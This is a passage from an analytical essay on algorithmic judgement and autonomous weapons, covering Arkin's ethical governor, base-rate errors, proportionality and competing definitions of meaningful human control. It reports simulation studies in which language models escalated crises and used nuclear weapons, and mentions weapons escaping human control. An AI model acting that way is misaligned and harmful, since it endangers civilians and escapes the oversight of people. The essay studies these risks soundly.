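Greater consistency could not have answered the complaint of the mother who was a few hundred euros short, since the tax authority applied the same rule to everyone in her position. She lacked what Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can provide this. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly objects that predictive algorithms draw their authority from facts about populations, whereas the law has tried to look closely at the individual.

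This idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who wrote that laws have to be general, so they will sometimes fit a case badly, and a judge should then decide as the lawmaker would have done if he had known of the case. The lawmakers who wanted parents to contribute to childcare costs presumably did not mean to bankrupt a mother who had paid nearly all of her share.

Taken literally, though, individual justice is hard to combine with treating like cases alike. A judge who thinks nine years is too long for a burglary must be comparing it with other burglaries, and what she knows about burglars comes from those she has already met. Since judges generalise too, the objection is more convincing as a demand for someone who can make exceptions than as a complaint that machines generalise. The benefits claimant who returned her form late because a neighbour's child was dying also needed someone who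 could make an exception. Katz and Zamir's results suggest that the models they tested would often apply the rule to the mother anyway if told to follow the law.

Defenders of machines can reply that discretion also lets in prejudice. An official who can spare this mother because she has paid nearly everything could also do so because she has a Dutch surname. The asylum figures show how much the outcome can depend on who decides, and the bail study suggests that what judges add to the file often makes their predictions worse.

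Congress acted on this worry in 1984, when it created a commission to write binding sentencing guidelines for federal judges. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith estimated that the expected gap between two typical judges' sentences fell from 17% to 11% after the guidelines took effect. Many judges resented them as too rigid, and in 2005 the Supreme Court made them advisory. The guidelines also moved some discretion to prosecutors, who could influence a sentence by choosing the charge. Software also moves discretion to the people who choose its data and thresholds. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the claim that judges can rely less on their own subjective choices by asking language models what a legal text means.

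European law already gives people some protection against fully automated decisions. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, is sceptical of such a right and would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, one that meets standards of accuracy, equality and due process. For bail, where the aim is mostly to predict, this seems to protect people better than a careless judge would. It would do less for the Dutch mother, because a system that is highly accurate across thousands of families can still be wrong about hers.

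Software can also look for noise without making the decision. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) suggests that it could flag a sentence that departs from the usual pattern in a way that might indicate bias, so that the judge reconsiders before finalizing it. Such a flag would catch justified exceptions as well as prejudiced sentences, so the judge would still have to explain why this offender is different.

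## The argument that machines could fight more lawfully than soldiers

Soldiers may have to decide whether to shoot while they are frightened, exhausted or grieving for a friend. A machine might therefore have even more room to improve on them than on judges, who give different sentences for the same burglary even when they are rested and safe. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in a 2009 book and a 2010 article that machines could improve on soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he does not expect robots to behave perfectly in battle, but he is convinced that they can behave more ethically than human soldiers.

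His first reason is that a robot need not protect itself. The soldier at the checkpoint may shoot the man with one hand in his coat because he could die if he waits. A robot could wait until it detected what the man was holding. If it was a detonator, the army would lose a machine, though the people behind the barrier would still be in danger. Robots could also carry sensors that soldiers lack, such as radar that works through walls, and combine information from many places faster than a person can. They would feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge.

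Arkin argues that soldiers can misread a situation because they have already made up their minds, and that robots would not have to make this mistake. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed a fighter was diving towards them, although the ship's own system showed the aircraft climbing. Arkin also suggests that robots serving alongside soldiers could report any crimes they recorded, which might make the soldiers behave better.

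Engineers could build such robots, but an army might want ones that behave differently. A general who had paid millions for a robot might well have it programmed to shoot first to protect it.

### The survey of soldiers in Iraq

Much of Arkin's evidence about people comes from the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team survey. In the late summer of 2006, the team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) describes this mistreatment as stealing from non-combatants, damaging their property needlessly, or hitting or kicking them.

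Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Seventeen percent of both groups thought that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and more than a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life. Respondents with high levels of anger were about twice as likely as those with low levels to report mistreating someone, which supports Arkin's claim that emotion leads soldiers to do wrong.

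Major General Gale Pollock, then the army's acting surgeon general, replied that the troops had not acted on such thoughts, and she credited their leaders and training. But in her own survey, a tenth of them admitted to some mistreatment. She was right, though, that an attitude is not a crime. The findings Arkin lists cover attitudes and lesser abuses, but not how often soldiers wrongly kill people, which is the figure his comparison needs most.

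Soldiers can also improve with training. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) covers a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq. Their leaders spent 60 to 90 minutes discussing ethics with them, using clips from films such as *Platoon*. Before the training, 13.6% of the 397 soldiers surveyed said they had needlessly damaged or destroyed private property. Three months after the training, 5.0% of another 421 soldiers said they had. The proportion willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% to 59%.

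The study had no untrained group for comparison, and some soldiers may have learned which answers the army wanted. But the results suggest that the standard set by human soldiers can change. Young and Heller complained that critics of autonomous weapons compare real machines with ideal soldiers, but Arkin risks the opposite mistake by comparing future robots with the soldiers of 2006.

### The ethical governor

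Arkin and his colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan designed software to keep an armed robot within the law. They called it an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running at a safe speed.

1. The robot's ordinary control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and information about the mission into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a hospital".
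3. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, it withholds force.
4. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions, some from the law of war and some from the orders for this mission. If the attack would break even one of them, it withholds force.
5. It checks whether the orders actually require an attack on such a target. If they don't, it withholds force.
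6. It searches for the weapon and firing position that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If every option would do more harm than the target's importance allows, it withholds force. Otherwise it permits the attack.

They tested a prototype in simulation. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft detected enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the control software proposed attacking them. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital and a block of flats, with a taxi parked nearby. The governor found a position from which a 500-pound bomb would damage neither building, and it permitted the attack even though the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

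The design sensibly makes doing nothing the default. Some of its gaps look easy for a programmer to fill. For instance, the search covered weapons and firing positions but not the option of waiting for the taxi to leave, which the duty of precaution might require.

A harder problem is that the governor can apply its rules only to what the robot's other software has recognised. Arkin and his colleagues acknowledged that they were assuming robots would eventually be able to tell different kinds of target apart in the confusion of battle. A rule against shooting people who surrender will not protect the man with the broken arm if the robot has classed him as an attacker. Arkin listed reliable recognition of combatants among several remaining "daunting problems", as well as turning the law into a form that machines can use. He thought it was too early to say whether the project would succeed.

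### The lives a ban would cost

The most serious moral challenge to a ban on robots in war is that, if they did fight more lawfully than soldiers, a ban would lead to the harm of people whom robots would have spared.

1. In a given war, soldiers would wrongly kill some number of innocent people.
2. Autonomous weapons doing the same work would wrongly kill fewer.
3. A ban would make armies use soldiers instead.
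4. So a ban would cost innocent lives.
5. Anyone who imposes a ban must be able to justify those deaths.

If soldiers would kill 100 bystanders and machines would kill 60, supporters of a ban would have to explain to the families of the 40 additional dead why the machines should still be banned. The argument doesn't rule out a good explanation, but saying that machines have no conscience may not persuade a parent whose daughter would have lived if machines had been used.

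One reply is that a legislature that bans a weapon kills nobody, and that the blame belongs to the soldiers who shoot the wrong people. This reply would be stronger if the legislature were a bystander, but the same state sends the soldiers and would be choosing them over machines it believed to be safer.

Someone who holds Pope Leo's view can answer that certain means are forbidden however many people they would save. Some rules in the law of war resemble this, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on using tear gas as a method of warfare, which applies even though tear gas might sometimes let soldiers clear a building without killing anyone inside. But a common reason for that ban is the fear that tear gas would lead to deadlier gases, so it is partly meant to save lives. That makes it a good precedent for banning autonomous weapons because they would cause more deaths in the long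 run, but a poor one for banning them even if they wouldn't.

The third premise is easier to attack. A rule that a person must decide whom to kill would not forbid better sensors or the governor. Most of the governor's steps are meant to withhold force, and it could also block a shot that a person had ordered. A remote operator has no more need to protect himself than a robot does, although Arkin points out that people have misused remotely operated drones too. The fair comparison is therefore between an autonomous weapon and a person with the best available help, and that difference might be much smaller than 40 deaths.

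Nobody can approve each shot against dozens of incoming missiles, and jamming can cut the link between an operator and a drone. In those cases a ban might lead to more deaths if the second premise is true, but no one has yet published evidence from real combat that would establish it. In 2013 Arkin supported a moratorium rather than a ban, which fits his argument because an army would first have to show that its weapons met the standard.

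### What an accuracy figure leaves out

A manufacturer might present test results as evidence for the second premise. Suppose they show that a system detects 95% of fighters and wrongly flags only 2% of civilians. In a village of 1,000 people, 20 of them fighters, the system would flag 19 of the fighters and about 20 of the 980 civilians. Roughly half of the people it identified as fighters would be civilians.

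The result depends heavily on how common fighters are, which statisticians call the base rate. The table shows the same system applied to different groups of people.

| People scanned | Fighters among them | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 475 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 19 | about 20 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 19 | about 200 |

A soldier with the same error rates would make the same mistakes. The arithmetic is therefore an objection to quoting an accuracy figure without saying where the army will use the system, rather than to machines as such. But machines make the case in the bottom row more likely. A patrol can question only so many people in a day, whereas software can search a whole population for fighters, as Israel's army reportedly used it to do in Gaza.

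A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each check wrongly flags 2% of civilians and their errors are independent, both will flag the same civilian only 0.04% of the time. In the village of 1,000, that is less than one person on average, and the two checks would still both flag 18 of the 20 fighters. But if the second check is another copy of the same software analyzing the same images, it will repeat the first one's mistakes.

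Copies of the same software can also go wrong together. If 1,000 checkpoints each have a human guard with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing an innocent person on any given day, one person dies each day on average. Identical machines could have the same average but make no mistakes on 999 days out of 1,000. On the remaining day, a festival brings people into the streets carrying something that the software mistakes for a weapon, and all 1,000 machines kill someone before anyone can correct the fault. In the terms of the previous section, this error is bias rather than noise.

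Something like this happened on a small scale in Iraq in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and, less than two weeks later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in all. In both cases the system had mistaken the aircraft for a missile.

The Australian benefits scandal showed that a uniform fault is easier to repair than a thousand separate bad habits, but repairing a weapon does not help the people it has already killed. However, Dubber and Lazar (2025) point out in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that a weapon that has escaped human control will eventually run out of fuel and ammunition, which limits the damage. They compare such an escape to an industrial accident and are much more worried about software that can copy itself.

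Test results can also go out of date because the enemy responds to the weapon. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how eight marines tried to reach a robot that engineers had trained to detect people walking. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight. That was an early system, and a better one would probably detect someone under a box, but real enemies will look for other ways to fool it.

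Such tricks may harm civilians. If fighters learn to look like farmers, the system in the village will miss more of them. The army can restore its detection rate by accepting weaker evidence, but if the system then flags 10% of civilians, it will flag 98 of them instead of 20. Fighters can also exploit a machine's lawful behaviour. If they discover that it never attacks near a cemetery, they have a reason to meet in cemeteries. Soldiers face the same tricks and also take time to learn them, but an experienced soldier may notice that something is odd before he can say what it is.

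### Proportionality has no agreed unit

A court could, at least in principle, check whether a machine hit a soldier or a civilian. Judging whether an attack was proportionate is different, because the law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify.

Arkin and his colleagues had to give the governor values for weighing a target's importance against harm to civilians. They ranked the importance of targets from 1 to 5 and classed the expected harm as none, low, medium or high. A target ranked 1 justified no harm to civilians, one ranked 2 justified low harm, targets ranked 3 or 4 justified medium harm, and only a target ranked 5 justified high harm. They said these values were purely hypothetical. An army using the governor would have to set its own, and someone would have to decide whether a convoy ranked 2 or 3 and whether harm to a family in a taxi counted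 as low.

People disagree about how much civilian harm a military advantage can justify. In 2000 a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor at The Hague said that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably value the two differently. Without an agreed measure, nobody can show that a machine judges proportionality better than soldiers do. A machine could be more consistent than soldiers and still approve attacks that kill too many civilians.

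Arkin can reply that the machine would at least obey whatever limit its commander had set, and that writing the limit down would let others criticize it. This is an advantage over relying on a commander's later claim that an attack seemed reasonable. But the value of a target changes. A convoy worth attacking at noon may be worth very little by three o'clock if the enemy has started to withdraw, and a limit set that morning will not reflect this unless a person or a machine reassesses it.

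### Language models in simulated crises

Reassessing a target requires a broader understanding of events than the governor had. Some armed forces have tested language models as planning aids, so researchers have tried putting such models in charge of imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulations of eight countries, all controlled by copies of the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a nuclear attack.

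All five models tested tended to escalate, even when the simulation began without a conflict. GPT-3.5's average escalation score more than doubled. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used nuclear weapons in about one action in 500, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time and once produced the explanation, "We have it! Let's use it."

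Those models are long out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models could choose among eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, but none of them ever chose any.

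All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini deliberately chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different stories, which may account for part of the difference.

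These results prove little about weapons. A model playing a president decides whether to threaten a rival, while the software in a drone has to tell a tank from a tractor, and skill or recklessness at the first task is almost no evidence of how software would perform at the second. All the players in both studies were language models, so neither study can show that people would have behaved better in the same game. The rules also influence the outcome. A model trained on many novels and strategy books in which crises escalate may be continuing a familiar kind of story, in a game where no one actually dies. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and warn that different instructions could have made the models more or less aggressive.

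The simulations cast doubt on one of Arkin's assumptions. In 2010 he wrote that motives such as revenge and the desire for power were alien to artificial intelligence. That was reasonable for a program made of explicit rules. But a language model learns from human writing, including things people wrote in anger, so it might reproduce vengeful decisions without feeling vengeful. GPT-5.2's response to deadlines also suggests that good conduct in one test may not carry over to a slightly different situation.

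### Whether lower risk makes war easier to start

Even if machines killed fewer civilians in each war, they could kill more overall by making wars more frequent. Suppose a war fought by soldiers kills 1,000 civilians and the same war fought by machines kills 500. If a government fights three wars with machines where it would have fought one with soldiers, 1,500 civilians die instead of 1,000. According to Dubber and Lazar, studies by the Red Cross, the United Nations and Human Rights Watch identify the temptation to use force more readily as a main concern.

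The objection assumes that danger to their own soldiers holds governments back, and sometimes it does. In April 1994, Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its troops, the United Nations cut its force to a few hundred, and in the following weeks the killers murdered hundreds of thousands of people, mostly Tutsi. But the case also shows that such restraint can do harm, since a government that could have sent machines might have been more willing to protect the victims.

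It is also unpleasant to keep soldiers in danger so that voters will object to wars. The philosopher Bradley Strawser has argued that an army must not expose its soldiers to risks that serve no purpose. Nobody proposes taking away soldiers' body armour to make war less likely. A critic can answer that armour reduces the risk to soldiers only slightly, while an army of machines might remove it altogether, so that a government would risk little except money by going to war.

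No one knows how much using robots would increase the number of wars, and the answer probably depends on the enemy. A state that attacks with robots may still face missile strikes on its cities. The temptation to attack is greatest when the enemy cannot strike back. In those cases, requiring a parliament to vote on each use of force might do as much good as restricting the weapon.

### Killing without emotion

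In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz challenge the idea that removing emotion makes killing more humane. They argue that some of the worst atrocities in history were systematic, and that autonomous weapons could carry the same moral dangers. Treating people as items to be processed makes it easier to see them as worth less, and the people who run the process gradually stop seeing themselves as responsible for it.

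Arkin's own article gives some support to this objection. It lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, taken from Hugo Slim. They include revenge, but also profit, strategic usefulness and the wish to eliminate people who might later become fighters. A calm person can act on any of the last three. Arkin also worries about "numbed killing", in which distance and technology keep soldiers from realising that they have killed people. He offers this as a reason to put ethical limits on the technology, and Renic and Schwarz would say that autonomy makes the numbness complete.

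Emotion sometimes protects people. In 1941, German units shot Jewish men, women and children in the occupied Soviet Union. The shooters' distress was a slight obstacle to the murders, and it was one reason the SS developed vans that killed with exhaust fumes.

Human conscience can be a weak safeguard against atrocity. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Józefów, Poland, told his men they were to shoot many of the town's Jews and let those who felt unable to take part step aside. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen of nearly 500 did so at first. Emotion can cause a massacre as well as stop one. At My Lai in Vietnam, in 1968, American soldiers who had recently lost comrades murdered hundreds of villagers. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, was so appalled that he landed between the soldiers and some of the surviving villagers and told his crew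 to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers.

A robot with an ethical governor would not have joined in at My Lai out of rage, and it would have refused an order to shoot the villagers as long as the prohibition stayed in its memory. But the army controls that memory. In the design by Arkin and his colleagues, changing a rule that came from the law of war needs special permission from two people. That is a good safeguard against a vengeful lieutenant, but not against a government that wants the massacre, because the government can appoint both people. It would then not have to persuade 500 policemen or worry about a dozen who might refuse, and the change would apply to every machine it owned.

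## What meaningful human control requires

Opponents of autonomous weapons want "meaningful human control", which roughly means that people keep enough understanding of a machine's use, authority over it and accountability for it that the decision remains theirs. A government that can rewrite the rules in every robot it owns has a great deal of control, but not this kind. Almost everyone in the debate now accepts "meaningful human control" or a similar phrase, largely because none of these phrases specifies how much control is enough.

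### Where the phrase came from

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36, a British campaign group. In March 2013 a British defence minister promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". A month later Article 36 welcomed the promise but pointed out that it was hard to reconcile with the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine, which described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the drone fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and would be "entirely legal" if the software properly assessed the law's requirements.

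The promise and the doctrine are compatible only if "human control" means very little. According to Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), another minister told the House of Commons in June 2013 that a few defensive weapons had an automatic mode, but that a person was always involved in setting its parameters. Article 36 had already argued that this could not be enough. Nobody expects an army to launch a weapon without setting some parameters, so requiring a person to be involved in setting them would not rule out any weapon.

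The group asked instead for three things in each attack. Its planners need information about the target area, the reason the system suggested this target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may hit several objects, but the group thought control would stop being meaningful if a weapon went on to make further attacks that each needed a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. Article 36 (2015) later added that control has to be more than a person pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

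Governments that disagreed about a ban could still accept the phrase "meaningful human control", and UNIDIR's paper helps to explain why. Using the phrase requires no technical knowledge or predictions about technology, and hardly anyone wants weapons that nobody controls. Each word can also be interpreted in different ways. Some people take control to mean that an operator watches the weapon and decides on every attack, while others think good design and reliable performance are enough. Campaigners could therefore define the weapons they wanted to ban as those without meaningful human control, as Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) does. An army could reply that all its weapons were already under such control.

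Many people also dropped the words "over individual attacks", which changes the demand considerably. An off switch gives a commander some control over a weapon, but it doesn't mean she has considered any particular attack. UNIDIR's paper suggests that a precise definition may not be necessary, since the law of war forbids "unnecessary suffering" without defining it. The comparison is fair, although states have had more than a century to argue about which weapons cause such suffering.

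### What the rival wordings permit

The US Department of Defense set out its own formula in Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, before Article 36's paper of April 2013. The directive requires designers to enable commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it aims to make failures that lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. The directive is thus mostly concerned with weapons that do something their commanders didn't intend. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the 2023 revision kept a further duty on people who authorise or operate the weapons it covers to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war.

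"Appropriate" can mean a lot of judgement or very little. American diplomats told the UN expert group in 2018 that the word was deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgement suits every situation. The judgement also concerns "the use of force", which is broader than an individual attack. A commander who decides it is right to send autonomous drones over a region has arguably exercised judgement over the use of force, even if she knows nothing about the people they will find there.

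On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the order also holds commanders personally accountable and calls for an annual review to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned the defence secretary in a letter that a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' use of judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. No news organisation seems to have reported a new text since then, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

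Practice could change without any change to the directive's wording if officers came to regard monitoring as the appropriate level of human judgement. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The new text anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous ones. It acknowledges that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which could be consistent with the new doctrine.

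The UN expert group's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combines the American term "judgement" with the campaigners' term "control". Britain used the same adjective in 2022, when it said that weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* welcomed this as an admission that states must set a limit, but complained about the lack of detail. The complaint was reasonable, because in 2017 Britain itself had called a working definition of human control "an essential first step" for the talks, as Article 36's *UK government* records. The UN text does at least give control a purpose, which is to ensure that people use the weapons lawfully, so the amount of control it requires depends on what compliance with the law takes in the circumstances.

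Pope Leo's "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" is the most demanding of these phrases. "Effective" presumably rules out a supervisor who cannot stop an attack in time, and "responsible" requires someone to answer for the attack. "Self-aware" is unusual because it describes the person's state of mind. An officer who approves a hundred names in an hour may have the authority she needs without being properly aware that she is deciding whether a hundred people live.

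All four wordings would probably allow a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. They differ over the drone described earlier, which patrols a large region and bombs any enemy troops it finds. Article 36 would reject it because it attacks repeatedly without a new human decision each time, and Leo would reject it because people have delegated a lethal decision to it. The Pentagon could approve the drone after testing and senior review. Under the UN wording, the answer would depend on whether the commander could keep its attacks lawful by limiting its area, flight time and targets.

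### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to explain what makes control meaningful. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which explains when people control their behaviour well enough to be responsible for it. Under this theory, whatever produces the behaviour must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. A shopper who pockets a bottle of perfume but would put it back if she saw a guard is responding to reasons, whereas someone with an overwhelming compulsion to steal would take it whatever reasons she had to stop.

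Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to people and machines working together. Their first condition, tracking, requires the whole arrangement to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Any number of programs and devices may lie between a person and the effect. One can test for tracking by changing the facts. If the man at the checkpoint drops his weapon and kneels, his captors have a strong reason to spare him, so a system that tracks their reasons will not fire.

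Their second condition, tracing, is that the system's actions lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use. She must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that other people may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. One person must meet both requirements, so an army can't satisfy the condition by combining an engineer who knows how the weapon works with a general who accepts the blame for it but doesn't understand it. Her responsibility may rest on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake for a child, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

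Australia's Robodebt scheme met the tracing condition fairly well but failed the tracking condition. Its designers could understand how the averaging worked, and government lawyers had warned them about it, so the false debts were easy to trace to people who should have known better. But the government's legitimate reason for the scheme was to recover overpayments, and the scheme did not respond to whether people had actually been overpaid. It demanded money from people who had reported their income honestly.

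A system can also fail by satisfying tracking but not tracing. A sentry at the checkpoint might reliably spare everyone who is surrendering, including the man with the broken arm, even though its manufacturer has gone bankrupt and nobody still working on it understands how it behaves. The sergeant on duty has read a one-page manual and assumes the manufacturer is responsible for anything the sentry does. The army could fix this without changing the machine by training an officer and giving her responsibility for it. If nobody could learn enough to understand the sentry, the army would have to stop using it, however well it behaved.

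On this theory, putting a person in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control and is not always necessary for it. Wood and Rebera note that a supervisor may not understand the system, may be unable to watch every step, may be too slow to intervene (as anyone would be in high-frequency share trading), or may trust the machine too much. Engineers can also use the theory to decide what to build, and commanders can use it to decide whom to train, while none of the official wordings provides this guidance.

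The theory's main difficulty is the word "relevant". An army of robots that massacres a village on a government's orders is responding perfectly to that government's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that those reasons are not moral, or not relevant. But then somebody has to decide which reasons count, and whether a commander's reasons outweigh those of the law or of the villagers. Purves and his co-authors would add that a machine cannot respond to moral reasons. The theory can survive that objection because it requires a response from the people and the machine together, and the machine could contribute by behaving differently when the facts change.

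### What each argument asks of control

The arguments in earlier sections imply different requirements for a person who controls a machine. Comparing two uses of a loitering munition makes the differences easier to see. This weapon is a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it.

In the first case, a commander sends the munition over a stretch of desert with no civilians. It attacks anything that emits the signals of an enemy air-defence radar, and after an hour it destroys itself harmlessly. Harpy, the radar-hunting munition, works broadly this way, and UNIDIR's paper describes it as already in use without human approval of each target. In the second case, the commander replaces the radar sensor with a camera and sets the munition to attack armed people in a town.

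| Argument | What it asks for | Radars in the desert | People in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | A person who judges the particular case | Mostly met, since she can settle the moral questions before launch | Not met, since new moral questions arise after launch |
| Dignity | A person who decides about the person who will die | Not strictly met if the radar has a crew, but a shell would treat them the same way | Not met |
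| Responsibility | Someone who understands the system and answers for it | Met if she knows its test results and sets its limits | Hard to meet, unless she is to blame for launching it at all |
| Consistency | A system that responds reliably to the right reasons | Met if tests show that it recognises enemy radars | Depends on its error rates, which no one has shown to be low enough |

In the desert case, the four arguments lead to nearly the same conclusion. The commander knows what a radar is for, why destroying it is worthwhile and who is likely to be near it, so little of moral importance should depend on the munition. Leo's principle is stricter, because the munition determines which radar crew will probably die. He would have less reason to object if the commander had identified a particular radar herself.

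In the town, all four arguments count against the munition, but for different reasons. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a policeman, a shopkeeper guarding his stock or a fighter who is about to surrender. Under the judgement argument, the munition is objectionable because no one considers which of these he is. The dignity argument counts against it because no one considers him as a person. The responsibility argument depends on what the commander knew. If she knew that the munition could not tell these people apart, the tracing condition is met, because she is plainly to blame for launching it. If she had good grounds to trust it and it made a mistake nobody could have foreseen, the result is the responsibility gap that worries Sparrow. Supporters of consistency object only because they have no good evidence that the munition would make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

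The arguments would lead to different conclusions if the munition improved. If years of honest testing showed that it wrongly attacked far fewer people than soldiers do, even in towns, the consistency argument would favour it. Anyone who worries about responsibility could accept it, provided that a trained officer had real power over its use and the state paid compensation for its mistakes. But the dignity argument would still apply, because no person would have decided whether to attack the man with the rifle. The judgement argument would apply too, unless the tests persuaded the argument's supporters that the munition could judge.

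The arguments also lead to different conclusions about requiring a person to approve each attack by video. That person may provide the judgement and the decision that the first two arguments require, if she has time to look. She may also make the decisions less consistent. In the New York bail study, judges seemed to predict worse when they departed from their usual pattern. If the same were true of people approving attacks, a supporter of consistency would want them to intervene less often.

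A partial compromise is to let the person block an attack but never order one that the machine has rejected. She could then show mercy, and her mistakes could not add to the machine's wrongful attacks. People could still die if she mistakenly stopped a gun from shooting down an incoming missile. Similarly, a judge could be allowed to shorten the sentence that software proposes but not lengthen it. That would preserve mercy but also favouritism, because the judge could shorten sentences only for defendants she liked.

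Article 36 also argued in a 2013 paper that the law of war gets its force from people who could break it and choose not to. People develop the law, too, by arguing about hard cases, such as how much civilian harm a target can justify. The group feared that if machines took over those decisions, the law would no longer rest on the moral decisions of individuals. This is a reason to keep people involved even where their judgement is no better than a machine's. It seems to require that people decide many hard cases, though perhaps not every case.

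### How long a judgement lasts

The commander in the desert made her decision up to an hour before the attack. A 1907 treaty set a time limit of this kind for unanchored sea mines, banning them unless they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them.

The time limit helps because conditions in the area can change. Suppose a civilian lorry crosses the area on average once every ten hours, at random times. The chance that at least one will appear in an hour is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. Over twelve hours it is 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70%. The commander might reasonably assume that the area will stay empty for an hour, but not for a whole day. UNIDIR's paper asks whether an army would simply reactivate a weapon at the end of each period. Twelve one-hour launches would carry the same 70% risk if nobody checked the area between them, so the limit helps only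 if it leads someone to check again before reactivating the weapon.

Other limits have similar weaknesses. A weapon that behaves predictably over the sea may not do so in a city, as UNIDIR's paper points out, and even a predictable action can have a surprising result. The munition may hit the kind of radar it should but set off ammunition nobody knew was beside it. Armies also tend to use weapons in places their designers never intended. Wood and Rebera add that users of an opaque system may be unable to choose limits that would prevent its mistakes.

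### Whether judgement before launch can count

Davidovic offers a test for when an earlier judgement is too remote. Human judgement must be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of what happened. She uses "explanation" in its ordinary sense, to mean the factors we would mention first if someone asked why things turned out as they did.

The strike on the radar easily passes this test, because a commander judged that enemy air defences in that area were worth attacking and that no civilians would be hurt. In the town, her judgement explains why somebody died that afternoon, but we would explain this particular man's death first by saying that the software classified him as a fighter. The official who chose the score at which software stops benefit payments is just as remote from any one claimant.

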